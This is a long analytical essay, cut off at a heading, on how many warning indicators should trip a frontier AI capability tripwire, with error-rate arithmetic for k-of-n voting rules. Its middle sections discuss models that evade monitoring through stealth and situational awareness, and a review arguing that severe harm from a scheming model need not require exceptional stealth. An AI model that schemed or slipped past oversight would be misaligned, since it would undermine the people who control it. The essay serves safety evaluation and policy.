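# Any, all or some: how many warning indicators should trip a frontier AI capability threshold

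## What a capability tripwire is and what it means to combine several indicators

A capability tripwire is a level of ability in an AI model that a developer or regulator sets in advance, along with a response that follows if there is evidence that a model has reached, or may have reached, that level. The level is normally a dangerous one, such as the ability to coach an amateur through making a biological weapon. The response is normally expensive, such as much tighter security or a halt to development. Developers look for the ability with several measurements at once, and these do not always agree, so someone has to decide how many must indicate the ability before the response follows.

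### The if-then commitment

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses "tripwire" to mean the capability that triggers an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them. His six candidates include advising a non-expert on chemical or biological weapons, raising a middling state's cyber operations to the standard of the top intelligence services, and automating AI research.

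Karnofsky's earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), works through one commitment in detail. The capability that triggers it is giving interactive advice good enough that a malicious actor would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes, the actor has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent.

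If a model can do that, its developer may deploy it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

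The conditional form is attractive because people can agree to it without agreeing on a forecast. Someone who thinks the capability will arrive next year can expect real safeguards soon, and someone who thinks it will never arrive can expect to do little more than run some tests.

Most frameworks tie the promise to a capability rather than to training compute or estimated risk. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, compares these options. Training compute, the amount of computation used to make a model, is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. An estimate of the actual risk, such as the probability of a given number of deaths, would be the most direct guide, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for these models. Capability is more closely related to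 danger than compute is, and easier to assess than risk.

The term "capability threshold" has no settled meaning. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) defined it for their 166 respondents as a level of capability plus adequate mitigations, and warned that other people use it for the capability alone. A reviewer who reads that a model is "below the threshold" should check which meaning is intended, because a model with the dangerous ability can still fall below the first kind of threshold if its safeguards are good.

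### How widespread these commitments are

The practice began about a year before Karnofsky named it. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework that December. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen developers promised to publish frameworks of this kind. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, and describe if-then commitments as a key part of them. Not every framework includes a capability tripwire, though. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in nine.

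Most of this is still voluntary, but legislatures have started to build on it. California's Senate Bill 53 sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, report that it has already inspired similar measures in New York and Illinois. They say the California law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. For now, that seems to let companies decide how to combine test results.

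It is unclear whether the commitments work. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders have seldom assessed whether developers comply. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades developers on safety, found that the leading companies' newer frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority, the two things a combining rule most needs. The frameworks also change quickly. Three versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between late April and early July 2026, so anyone checking a decision against a developer's rule needs the version in force when the decision was made.

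Developers have acted on these commitments. According to Bengio and colleagues, several announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. They applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Capability testing usually leaves this kind of uncertainty.

### From readings to a decision

Nobody would need a rule for combining several indicators if there were one decisive test. For the weapons tripwire, researchers would give determined people with no relevant expertise basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and see whether they succeed more often than a control group without the model. Nobody is going to run this test, because any participant who succeeded would release a real weapon.

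Developers can run only approximations, and the Carnegie Endowment primer ranks several by how close they come. Participants might attempt laboratory tasks as hard as the real ones, but with a harmless substitute for the pathogen. Researchers might have a human expert play the part of a future AI over a chat channel. This doesn't measure any particular model, but it shows which steps are hardest and provides material for quicker tests. The cheapest approximations are sets of questions about biology and chemistry, which were the most common approach in 2024.

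Karnofsky calls the hardest test that could in principle be run and used a "limit eval". He proposes designing easier-to-run tests around it, so that failing one of them is strong evidence that the model would fail the limit eval. Even a limit eval would leave some doubt, because a model that passes a test in a controlled setting may not add to danger in the world. If a model does well on a limit eval, he suggests assuming a strong possibility that it has the capability and acting accordingly.

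Each of these measurements can understate or overstate a model's capability. A model may look harmless because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or it may look dangerous because it has memorised the answers to similar questions. This is why testers tend to use several measurements.

An indicator is one measurement that bears on a tripwire: a benchmark score, an expert panel's judgement, or the result of an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. Its bound is the value at which it counts as firing. Reducing a reading to a yes or a no loses a good deal of information. With a bound of 80 percent, for example, scores of 79 and 20 count the same.

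The combining rule turns the indicators' yes-or-no results into a single yes or no. The any-rule trips the tripwire when at least one indicator fires, and the all-rule does so only when every indicator fires. More generally, a k-of-n rule trips it when at least k of the n indicators fire, so the any-rule is 1-of-n and the all-rule is n-of-n. Engineers write a two-out-of-three rule as "2oo3".

Here is an invented set of results for the weapons tripwire.

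| Indicator | Bound | Reading | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology question set | 80% correct | 86% | Yes |
| Expert panel's grade for the model's advice (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Uplift study: success rate of novices with the model, relative to novices without it | 2.0 times | 1.3 times | No |
| Harmless laboratory task that the model plans from start to finish | 50% of runs succeed | 31% | No |

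If two of the four indicators fire, the any-rule and a 2-of-4 rule trip, but a 3-of-4 rule and the all-rule do not. Two companies with the same evidence about the same model could therefore act differently because of their rules, and one would be locking down its servers while the other would be preparing a launch.

The choice of rule matters here only because the indicators disagree. If all four or none had fired, every rule would have given the same result. A developer can therefore use a vague or badly chosen rule for years without trouble, as long as its models are either clearly weak or clearly dangerous. When the indicators disagree, a company with a launch date has the strongest motive to choose the convenient reading, which is the argument for writing the rule down beforehand. In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still listed how to determine that a threshold has been crossed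 among its open questions.

A k-of-n rule only counts how many indicators fire, so it gives the question set and the uplift study equal weight, though most people would find the second far more worrying. How strict a tripwire is depends as much on the bounds as on the rule. Lowering the last two bounds in the table to 1.2 times and 30 percent would make all four indicators fire, so even the all-rule would trip. Keeping those two as they are and raising the first two to 90 percent and 4.5 would mean that none fires, so even the any-rule would not trip. Readers therefore need to know the bounds before they can judge whether requiring all indicators to agree is lax or whether acting on any single indicator is cautious.

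### Two ways to be wrong

A rule gives one of two answers, and the model either has the capability or lacks it. That makes four possible outcomes.

| | The tripwire trips | The tripwire does not trip |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | Correct detection | Missed detection |
| The model does not have the capability | Spurious trip | Correctly no trip |

After a spurious trip, the developer spends money and time on safeguards the model did not need, and everyone else loses some of the model's benefits because it arrives late or with restrictions. If the tripwire misses a dangerous model, the developer puts that model into use, or leaves its weights vulnerable to theft, without the protection the tripwire was meant to ensure.

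A missed detection can do far more harm than a false alarm. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. That alone doesn't justify a rule that avoids missed detections however many false alarms result. He also counts the delay to useful applications as a real cost, and says a good tripwire's safeguards must prevent more expected damage than they cost.

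Choosing k means trading false alarms against missed detections. Any set of readings that trips a 3-of-4 rule also trips a 2-of-4 rule, but some sets trip only the 2-of-4 rule. So if the bounds stay fixed, raising k can remove trips but not add them. This prevents some false alarms but also causes some missed detections. How many of each depends on how often the indicators err and whether they err together.

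Under any rule, nobody can directly observe which row of the table a model belongs in, which is why developers need indicators. A developer that adds safeguards after a tripwire trips and then sees no harm still doesn't know whether the trip was a false alarm or the safeguards worked.

### Warnings that come early on purpose

Designers often deliberately set an indicator's bound below the dangerous level. If the indicator is then triggered and experts conclude that the model falls well short of the dangerous ability, that is not a false alarm.

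Bounds are set below the dangerous level because models improve between tests and safeguards take time to build. A bound exactly at the dangerous level would give no warning. Under its original 2023 policy, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) and aimed to place its bounds a sixfold increase short of the level that worried it. If a model falls just short of the bound at one test, it will have at most four times the effective compute by the next. That test can then show that the model has passed the bound while it is still at least a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level, which leaves room to stop.

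The calculation holds only if ability grows with compute roughly as the company expects. Better ways of prompting the model or training it further could use up the margin between tests.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names the two levels separately. A "Critical Capability Level" is the level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. An "alert threshold" is an early-warning bound meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most such plans centre on safeguards, but if Google judges the risks acceptable and the model still distant from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold.

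That last provision is reasonable, since a bound that every new model crosses without being dangerous no longer helps identify dangerous models. But the provision also allows a developer to move a bound just after a model has crossed it. A reviewer would want to see the evidence that the model was far from the capability threshold, and to know whether the developer decided beforehand what evidence would suffice.

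The rows in the two-by-two table above suit a rule meant to detect the dangerous level itself. For an early-warning rule, the upper row should read "the model has the capability or could reach it before the next assessment". A designer who keeps the old rows will record every well-timed warning as a spurious trip, conclude that the indicators are oversensitive, and raise the bounds until the rule no longer gives early warning. An early-warning rule can still trip spuriously, but only when the model is too far from the level to reach it before the next assessment.

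## Sorting indicators by how they relate to the danger

Counting how many indicators fire makes sense if they all measure the same thing, but often they don't. Two cyber tests might cover two different ways of doing damage, two skills that an attacker needs at the same time, or one skill measured twice. One test firing without the other means something different in each case, so a designer should work out what the indicators measure before arguing about k.

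Most pairs of indicators can be sorted by imagining a model that actually has the ability behind one indicator but lacks the ability behind the other. If that model would still be dangerous, the abilities are separate routes to harm. If it would be harmless, they are components of a single route. If no such model is possible because both indicators measure the same ability, the indicators are repeated measurements.

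| Relation | What a split result suggests | How to combine |
|---|---|---|
| Separate routes | The model has one way of causing harm and lacks the other | Either ability is enough |
| Components of one route | The model has only part of what the harm requires | The danger needs both abilities |
| Repeated measurements | One of the readings is wrong | Vote |

Of the four invented weapons indicators, the question set and the expert panel both measure what the model knows and can explain, so they are close to repeated measurements. The laboratory task measures another component, planning practical work. The uplift study comes closer to measuring the whole danger. The question set and the panel were the two indicators that fired, so the "two out of four" result came from finding one ability twice.

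### Separate routes

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can, without human intervention, find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems in real use. (A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) The second is that the model, given only a high-level goal, can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

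One condition is enough because a criminal group that already knows how to run an intrusion may lack only the exploits, and a model that supplies them is dangerous even if it could never run the intrusion itself. If OpenAI required both conditions, such a model would count as below Critical. Averaging the two would also understate the danger, since a poor score on one condition would hide a very good score on the other. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached Critical, and summarised the model's ability in words close to the exploit condition alone.

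The "either" applies to the conditions, though, and doesn't imply that any one test should be decisive. How to combine the evidence for a single condition is a separate decision. The exploit condition covers many systems and every severity level, so a single good benchmark score is weak evidence for it. OpenAI used public and private benchmarks together with expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system.

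### Components of one route

In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" to its framework to cover harm that is significant but less than severe. One of them, the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, combines the ability to get around basic oversight (stealth) with the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running (situational awareness). A model reaches this level when its reasoning gives it enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

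A model would need both abilities to evade monitoring. If it can't avoid a simple monitor, it gets caught even if it understands its situation perfectly, and it has no reason to try slipping past a monitor it doesn't realise is there.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 post by a team member at the research group GovAI, calls the definition "notably vague" and says outsiders can't tell which evaluations would decide whether a model has reached it. That is a fair complaint, but "cannot rule out" does mean that to classify a model as below this level, Google needs good evidence that at least one of the abilities is too weak. A negative result on a stealth test is good evidence only if the test rarely misses stealth.

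### Repeated measurements

When several tests measure the same ability, a disagreement between them is about one fact, whether the model has that ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice, gives a simple example in which testers ask for the same chemical procedure in two phrasings, to check that the score reflects knowledge and not the wording. If the model answers one correctly but not the other, testers ask which result to believe rather than conclude that it has half a dangerous ability.

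Voting suits this question because it is statistical. A designer who knows how often each test fires when the ability is present and when it is absent can choose k to get a tolerable balance of errors. This justification doesn't extend to voting across routes or components. If a test of one route indicates that a model can cause harm, three negative results from tests of other routes are no reassurance.

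### Why a danger with two components doesn't need two firing tests

Even if the danger requires both abilities, it doesn't follow that both tests must fire, because tests can be wrong about what the model can do.

Suppose a model has both abilities, and testers have one test for each. Each test detects its ability with probability 0.8, and the tests err independently, so both detect their abilities with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The all-rule therefore misses 36 percent of models that have the full capability, though each test alone misses only 20 percent of models with its ability. If the capability requires m abilities, the rule misses 1 − 0.8^m of the models that have it, which is 49 percent for three abilities and 67 percent for five.

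The any-rule doesn't work well either. If each test also fires 10 percent of the time when its ability is absent, the any-rule would miss only 4 percent of models with both abilities. But it would trip for 82 percent of models with just one, which are harmless by definition.

Two better remedies still require the model to seem to have each ability. One is to lower each test's bound, which might, for example, raise detection to 95 percent and false alarms to 25 percent. The other is to use several tests for each ability and combine their results by vote.

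| Rule for a danger that needs two abilities | Misses, if the model has both | Trips, if the model has only one |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests fire | 36% | 8% |
| Either test fires | 4% | 82% |
| Both tests fire, with lower bounds | 10% | 24% |
| Each ability has two tests, and at least one fires | 8% | 18% |
| Each ability has three tests, and at least two fire | 20% | 2.5% |

Lowering the bounds is the remedy that has little downside. Each test will fire wrongly more often, but the all-rule can tolerate many of these errors, because a model with only one of the abilities trips the rule only if the other test fires by mistake. Someone who insists on an all-rule should therefore usually accept rather sensitive tests.

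Extra tests cost money, but they can reduce both misses and spurious trips. Replacing one test per ability with three, and requiring at least two to be positive, cuts misses from 36 to 20 percent and spurious trips from 8 to 2.5 percent. These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent, which is optimistic when the tests share a model and a testing team.

### Breaking a danger into components

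Developers often look for components of the danger because they are easier to test than the whole. In one method, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, experts identify an obstacle that stops most people from causing the harm, such as a novice's lack of practical laboratory skill, and testers check whether the model removes it. If the model leaves at least one bottleneck in place, the developer can argue that the risk is low even without safeguards. If the model removes every bottleneck the experts can identify, the developer may add precautionary safeguards or move on to more realistic tests.

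In effect this is an all-rule, so one faulty test can clear a dangerous model. If the experts name four bottlenecks, and each test wrongly finds its bottleneck still in place 20 percent of the time, at least one test will clear a fully capable model 59 percent of the time. That chance rises as experts divide the danger into more bottlenecks.

Developers can reduce this problem by requiring more than a narrow failure before they treat a bottleneck as intact. In one approach the Forum describes, a bottleneck counts as intact only if novices using the model perform well below human experts on the key tasks. This applies the lower-bound remedy, but it also assumes, as the Forum acknowledges, that novices performing well below expert level don't pose enough risk to matter.

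Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research go further in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* and propose mapping all the smaller abilities that lead up to a dangerous one. They call these "precursory capabilities". Each is a "but for" skill, without which the larger action would be impossible. They took the idea from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold step by step.

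Pistillo and Stix give the example of a thief robbing a vault. The thief must be a competent locksmith, which takes skill with tools, a steady hand and knowledge of how locks work. At a more basic level, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. Pistillo and Stix arrange these precursor skills by how close they come to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They want developers to report each precursor to government AI safety institutes when they first find it, before deployment.

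*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes using the precursors themselves as tripwires, in place of today's loosely worded capability levels. That gives a reviewer something more definite to check than a phrase like "meaningfully improved assistance". But it would be a mistake to apply an any-rule to the whole list and attach one heavy response to it, because nearly all models will have the basic precursors. The absence of a basic precursor rules out the larger ability, but its presence is only weak evidence for it. Precursors close to the red line are rarer, and finding one is more informative. It makes sense to report the early precursors and save the expensive safeguards for the late ones.

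Pistillo also raises objections to his own proposal. People may not understand AI capabilities well enough to draw up an accurate list, and new capabilities may appear faster than anyone can revise it. Experts may never agree on which precursors matter. An international standard typically takes about three years to develop, which is a long time in this field. He replies that developers could start with the parts they already agree on while the standards bodies catch up. That seems workable for reporting, but it is less reassuring for a tripwire that clears a model whenever one item on the list is missing, because a single wrong item could clear a dangerous model.

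### When a component turns out not to be needed

The most serious problem with components is that the experts may be wrong about what the harm requires. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible example. Google DeepMind had published an argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer doesn't share). The argument relied on the claim that a scheming model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.

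The reviewers judged the need for such exceptional stealth "not established" and gave two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases nobody was being stealthy, but a single change went through a privileged channel and the ordinary checks didn't stop it.

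Both were accidents, so they don't show how easily a model could do the same thing deliberately. The Knight Capital loss was also below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the mark of severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the stronger example. The original argument depends on ordinary oversight stopping all but the most skilled people from doing severe damage, and one case of such damage getting past it is enough to put that in doubt.

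The Frontier Model Forum lists other ways a bottleneck can fail. A model that does badly at thinking up new biological threats may still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. Better tools may come out after the assessment. An attacker can combine two models, using one for ideas and the other for practical details, so that each makes up for the other's weakness.

The designer has to change the rule to fix this kind of error, because more testing won't help. If the harm doesn't require ability B, even a perfect test of B will clear every dangerous model that lacks it. When experts doubt that a component is needed, the cautious choice is to drop it from the list of requirements. Dropping it can make the threshold trip in more cases but never in fewer.

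Another option is to add a route that doesn't depend on the breakdown. The Forum describes threat simulations, such as an uplift study on a safe version of an attack's core steps. A worrying result should count even if one of the supposed bottlenecks appears intact. These studies are too expensive to run on every model, but they are well worth considering when only one doubtful bottleneck keeps a model below the tripwire.

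### A nested rule

The three relations combine into one rule. The model appears to have an ability if enough of the tests for that ability indicate it. A route is open if the model appears to have every ability the route requires. The tripwire trips if any route is open.

Google derives its critical levels in a similar order, first identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. Reactor protection systems also nest their rules. Sensors vote on each condition, and any one condition can shut the reactor down. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which Barrett and colleagues reviewed, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues treat a model as incapable unless it passes at least four of five tests of one ability and at least nine of eleven tests of the other. They call the exact numbers somewhat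 arbitrary.

Suppose route 1 requires abilities A and B, and route 2 requires only ability C. Each ability has three tests, and the designer counts the ability as present if at least two of them fire. Three models produce these results.

| | Tests of A that fire | Tests of B that fire | Tests of C that fire | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 9 | No trip |
| Model Y | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 of 9 | Trips by route 2 |
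| Model Z | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 of 9 | Trips by route 1 |

Model X sets off more tests than either of the other models, but it is the only one that doesn't trip the tripwire. It clearly has A, but A does no harm without B. Model Y sets off only two tests, but both indicate an ability that is dangerous by itself. A flat rule requiring four of the nine tests would trip for X but not for Y, and no other value of k would classify both models correctly.

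Model X may still have B. If each test detects its ability 80 percent of the time, a model that has B will set off one test or none about 10 percent of the time. Since Model X certainly has A, route 1 is closed only if it lacks B, so the sensible next step is to test for B again.

With the same two-out-of-three vote throughout, the tests miss about 10 percent of the models that can follow route 2. They miss about 20 percent of those that can follow route 1, because failing to detect either ability is enough to miss the model. To bring the route 1 figure down to 10 percent, the designer would have to detect A and B about 95 percent of the time each, by lowering their bounds or accepting one firing test out of three. A route that requires more abilities needs more sensitive tests of each one to keep the same miss rate.

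## Calculating errors and choosing how many indicators must fire

After grouping the tests by the ability they measure, a designer has to choose k for each group, the number of tests that must fire before the model counts as having the ability. Each test has a detection rate, p, which is the probability that it fires when the model has the ability, and a false-firing rate, q, which is the probability that it fires when the model lacks it. The designer can use p, q and k to calculate how often the vote will miss a model that has the ability and how often it will trip the threshold for one that lacks it.

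To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the tripwire depends on a single ability, so one vote among the tests decides whether it trips. Suppose also that the tests err independently, so an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Real tests often share faults, which can change the results a good deal.

### Error rates for each rule

If all n tests have the same p, the probability that exactly i of them fire on a capable model is C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i tests out of n. The detection rate of a k-of-n rule is the sum of these terms from i = k to i = n:

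Detection rate = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

The same sum with q in place of p gives the spurious-trip rate:

Spurious-trip rate = Σ C(n, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(n − i)

The detection rate reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n for the any-rule, because that rule misses only if every test misses, and to p^n for the all-rule. If the tests have different detection rates, the all-rule's rate is the product of those rates. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) gives this result and the general formulas.

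If four tests each have a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-firing rate of 0.1, the chance that exactly two fire on a capable model is 6 × 0.8² × 0.2², or 15.4 percent. The chance that exactly three fire is 41.0 percent, as is the chance that all four fire. Adding the three unrounded figures gives the 2-of-4 rule a detection rate of 97.3 percent.

| Rule | Detects a capable model | Misses a capable model | Trips for a harmless model | Trips at least once in ten independent checks of harmless models |
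|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-rule (1-of-4) | 99.8% | 0.2% | 34.4% | 98.5% |
| 2-of-4 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 5.2% | 41.6% |
| 3-of-4 | 81.9% | 18.1% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| All-rule (4-of-4) | 41.0% | 59.0% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Each increase in k prevents fewer spurious trips than the one before and adds more misses. Requiring two tests to fire instead of one cuts the rate of spurious trips by 29 percentage points and raises the miss rate by less than three points. Requiring four instead of three cuts spurious trips by less than half a point and raises the miss rate by 41 points.

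The two extreme rules get worse as the number of tests grows. With 20 such tests, the any-rule would trip for 88 percent of harmless models, and the all-rule would detect only about 1 percent of capable ones. A 9-of-20 rule would make each kind of error less than once in 5,000 models, if the errors were independent. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997), a review of sensor networks, reports the general result that neither extreme is optimal for a large number of sensors.

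Skipping a test also changes the error rates. Suppose the developer runs out of time for one of the four tests and counts it as not having fired. The 2-of-4 rule then becomes 2-of-3, which misses 10.4 percent of capable models, nearly four times as many as before. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, point out that the number of votes required needs adjusting when some decisions are missing. A written rule should therefore give a k for each number of completed tests, or require the developer to finish them all.

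### Ten checkpoints

Developers test many times, both during a model's training and when they build its successors. If a rule's spurious-trip rate is f at each checkpoint and the checkpoints are independent, the chance of at least one spurious trip in ten is 1 − (1 − f)^10. A rate of 5.2 percent per checkpoint gives a 41.6 percent chance over ten. Keeping that chance below 5 percent requires a rate of about 0.5 percent or less per checkpoint. Of the four rules, only 3-of-4 and the all-rule have rates that low, and even 3-of-4 misses 18 percent of capable models.

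But successive checkpoints aren't independent, because they are similar models taking much the same tests. If a question set fires because its answers leaked into the training data, it will probably fire again at the next checkpoint. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, build a mathematical model of this kind of testing in which old results carry over to the next AI system as long as the tests stay the same. They say it would be a mistake to treat each round as a "blank slate".

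If results carried over completely, ten checkpoints would be no more likely to produce a spurious trip than one. The true probability for the 2-of-4 rule is therefore probably between 5 and 42 percent, depending on how much the models and tests change.

Carry-over also makes retesting less useful for catching a missed capability, so a developer who wants a real second chance needs new tests. The 3-of-4 rule would miss the same capability twice in a row 3.3 percent of the time if checkpoints were independent, but still 18 percent of the time with complete carry-over.

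### Comparing rules at the same spurious-trip rate

Much of the difference between the any-rule's high sensitivity and the all-rule's very low sensitivity in the four-test table comes from giving both rules the same bounds. A fair comparison requires setting each rule's bounds separately, so that both have the same spurious-trip rate, and then checking which rule detects more.

Suppose two tests each produce a score that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for a model without the capability and 2 for a model with it. If both bounds are 1.28, each test fires falsely 10 percent of the time. The any-rule then detects 94 percent of capable models and the all-rule 58 percent, but the any-rule trips spuriously for 19 percent of models without the capability, compared with 1 percent for the all-rule.

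The two rules can also be compared with spurious trips held at 5 percent for both. Under the any-rule, each test may then fire falsely 2.5 percent of the time, so the bound is 1.95. A capable model's average score is barely above that, so each test detects the capability 52 percent of the time, and at least one does so 77 percent of the time. Under the all-rule, each test may fire falsely 22 percent of the time, because 0.22 squared is about 0.05, so the bound is 0.76. Each test then detects the capability 89 percent of the time, and both do so 80 percent of the time.

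| Method, with spurious trips held at 5% | Bound | Detects a capable model |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 1.64 | 64% |
| Any-rule | 1.95 on each test | 77% |
| All-rule | 0.76 on each test | 80% |
| Average of the two scores | 1.16 on the average | 88% |

So the all-rule is slightly better here, though it looked much worse with fixed bounds. Its lead grows if the designer tolerates fewer spurious trips. At a spurious-trip rate of 1 percent, it detects 58 percent of capable models, while the any-rule detects 49 percent. The any-rule is ahead if the designer tolerates a rate above about 11 percent, so neither rule is more sensitive in general.

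Suppose the four tests' scores also follow normal distributions, and the designer adjusts the bounds for each rule to keep spurious trips at 5 percent. The any-rule then detects 91 percent of capable models, 2-of-4 and 3-of-4 both detect 97 percent, and the all-rule detects 92 percent. With fixed bounds, detection ranged from 41 to nearly 100 percent. An imperfect choice of k therefore matters much less if the designer can set the bounds afterward, and there is some reason to avoid both the any-rule and the all-rule.

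### What a vote throws away

Averaging beats both voting rules because a vote ignores how far each score is from its bound. If a model scores 1.5 on both tests, the any-rule doesn't trip, because neither score reaches its bound of 1.95. But this pair of scores is about seven times as likely from a capable model as from a harmless one, and its average is above the averaging rule's bound of 1.16. If another model scores 2.0 on one test and −1.0 on the other, the any-rule trips, even though this pair is about seven times as likely from a harmless model.

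At the same 5 percent spurious-trip rate, averaging the four tests' scores detects 99.5 percent of capable models, while the best voting rule detects 97 percent.

Before averaging scores, though, a designer has to put them on a common scale, and it is hard to say how many points on a question set equal one grade from an expert panel. The example also assumes that the two tests are equally informative and that the distributions are known. Combining votes requires less information and is easier to write into a policy. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) found that combining yes-or-no decisions from three or more sensors can outperform the most reliable sensor.

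A compromise is to add a little information to each vote. Thomopoulos and colleagues had each sensor send one or more extra bits describing the quality of its decision, and the results became comparable to those from pooling the full data. For a tripwire, testers could record whether each score was far below, just below, just above or far above its bound.

### Choosing k from costs and the prior

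To choose between the rules, a designer needs to know how bad each error is and how likely it is, before any testing, that the model has the capability (the prior).

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a set of results points to the capability. It is the probability of those results if the model has the capability, divided by their probability if it doesn't. In the four-test example, each test that fires multiplies the ratio by 8 (0.8/0.1), and each test that doesn't fire divides it by 4.5 (0.9/0.2). If two tests fire and two don't, the ratio is 8² / 4.5², or about 3.2.

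The rule with the lowest average cost, which Kallas gives in a more general form, is to trip when

likelihood ratio > (1 − prior) / (prior × R)

where R is the cost of a missed detection divided by the cost of a spurious trip. This version assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. With a prior of 10 percent, the right-hand side is 9/R.

| Tests that fire | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the capability after testing | Tripping is worthwhile if a miss costs more than |
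|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.03% | 3,700 spurious trips |
| 1 | 0.09 | 1% | 103 spurious trips |
| 2 | 3.2 | 26% | 2.8 spurious trips |
| 3 | 114 | 93% | 0.08 spurious trips |
| 4 | 4,096 | 99.8% | 0.002 spurious trips |

If only one of the four tests fires, the capability is less likely than it was before testing, because the three tests that didn't fire outweigh the one that did. Acting on that result makes sense only if a miss is at least 100 times as bad as a spurious trip. The 2-of-4 rule is best when a miss is between about 3 and 100 times as bad, and the 3-of-4 rule is best when it is between about 0.08 and 3 times as bad. If a miss is more than 3,700 times as bad, the developer should apply the safeguards even if no test fires, so running the tests doesn't affect the decision.

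If a miss does as much harm as ten spurious trips, the average harm per hundred models equals that of 31 spurious trips under the any-rule, 7 under the 2-of-4 rule, 18 under the 3-of-4 rule and 59 under the all-rule.

The designer can also calculate k directly. It is the smallest whole number greater than

[ln((1 − prior) / (prior × R)) + n × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))] / ln(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)))

For the four tests, with a 10 percent prior and R = 10, this expression is 1.65, so k is 2. *On Generalized Optimal Hard Decision Fusion* (Rahaman and Khan, 2017) gives the version for a 50 percent prior when the two kinds of error are equally bad, and k is also 2 for these tests under that version.

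Their proof shows why the designer needs to consider only k-of-n rules when the tests are equally good. Viswanathan and Varshney count 168 rules for four sensors, and 7,581 for five, in which an extra firing test never cancels a trip. But if every test has the same p and q, the likelihood ratio depends only on how many fire and rises with each one, so the best rule is to trip at or above some count.

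The prior matters as much as how bad a miss is relative to a spurious trip. If the prior falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the any-rule is worthwhile only when a miss is more than about 1,130 times as bad as a spurious trip. If it rises to 50 percent, 11 times as bad is enough. The best k should therefore fall as models get closer to the dangerous level. This complicates if-then commitments, whose appeal is that people can agree to them without agreeing on a forecast. People who disagree about how soon the capability will arrive may agree on the tripwire and its response but still want different values of k.

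### When some tests are better than others

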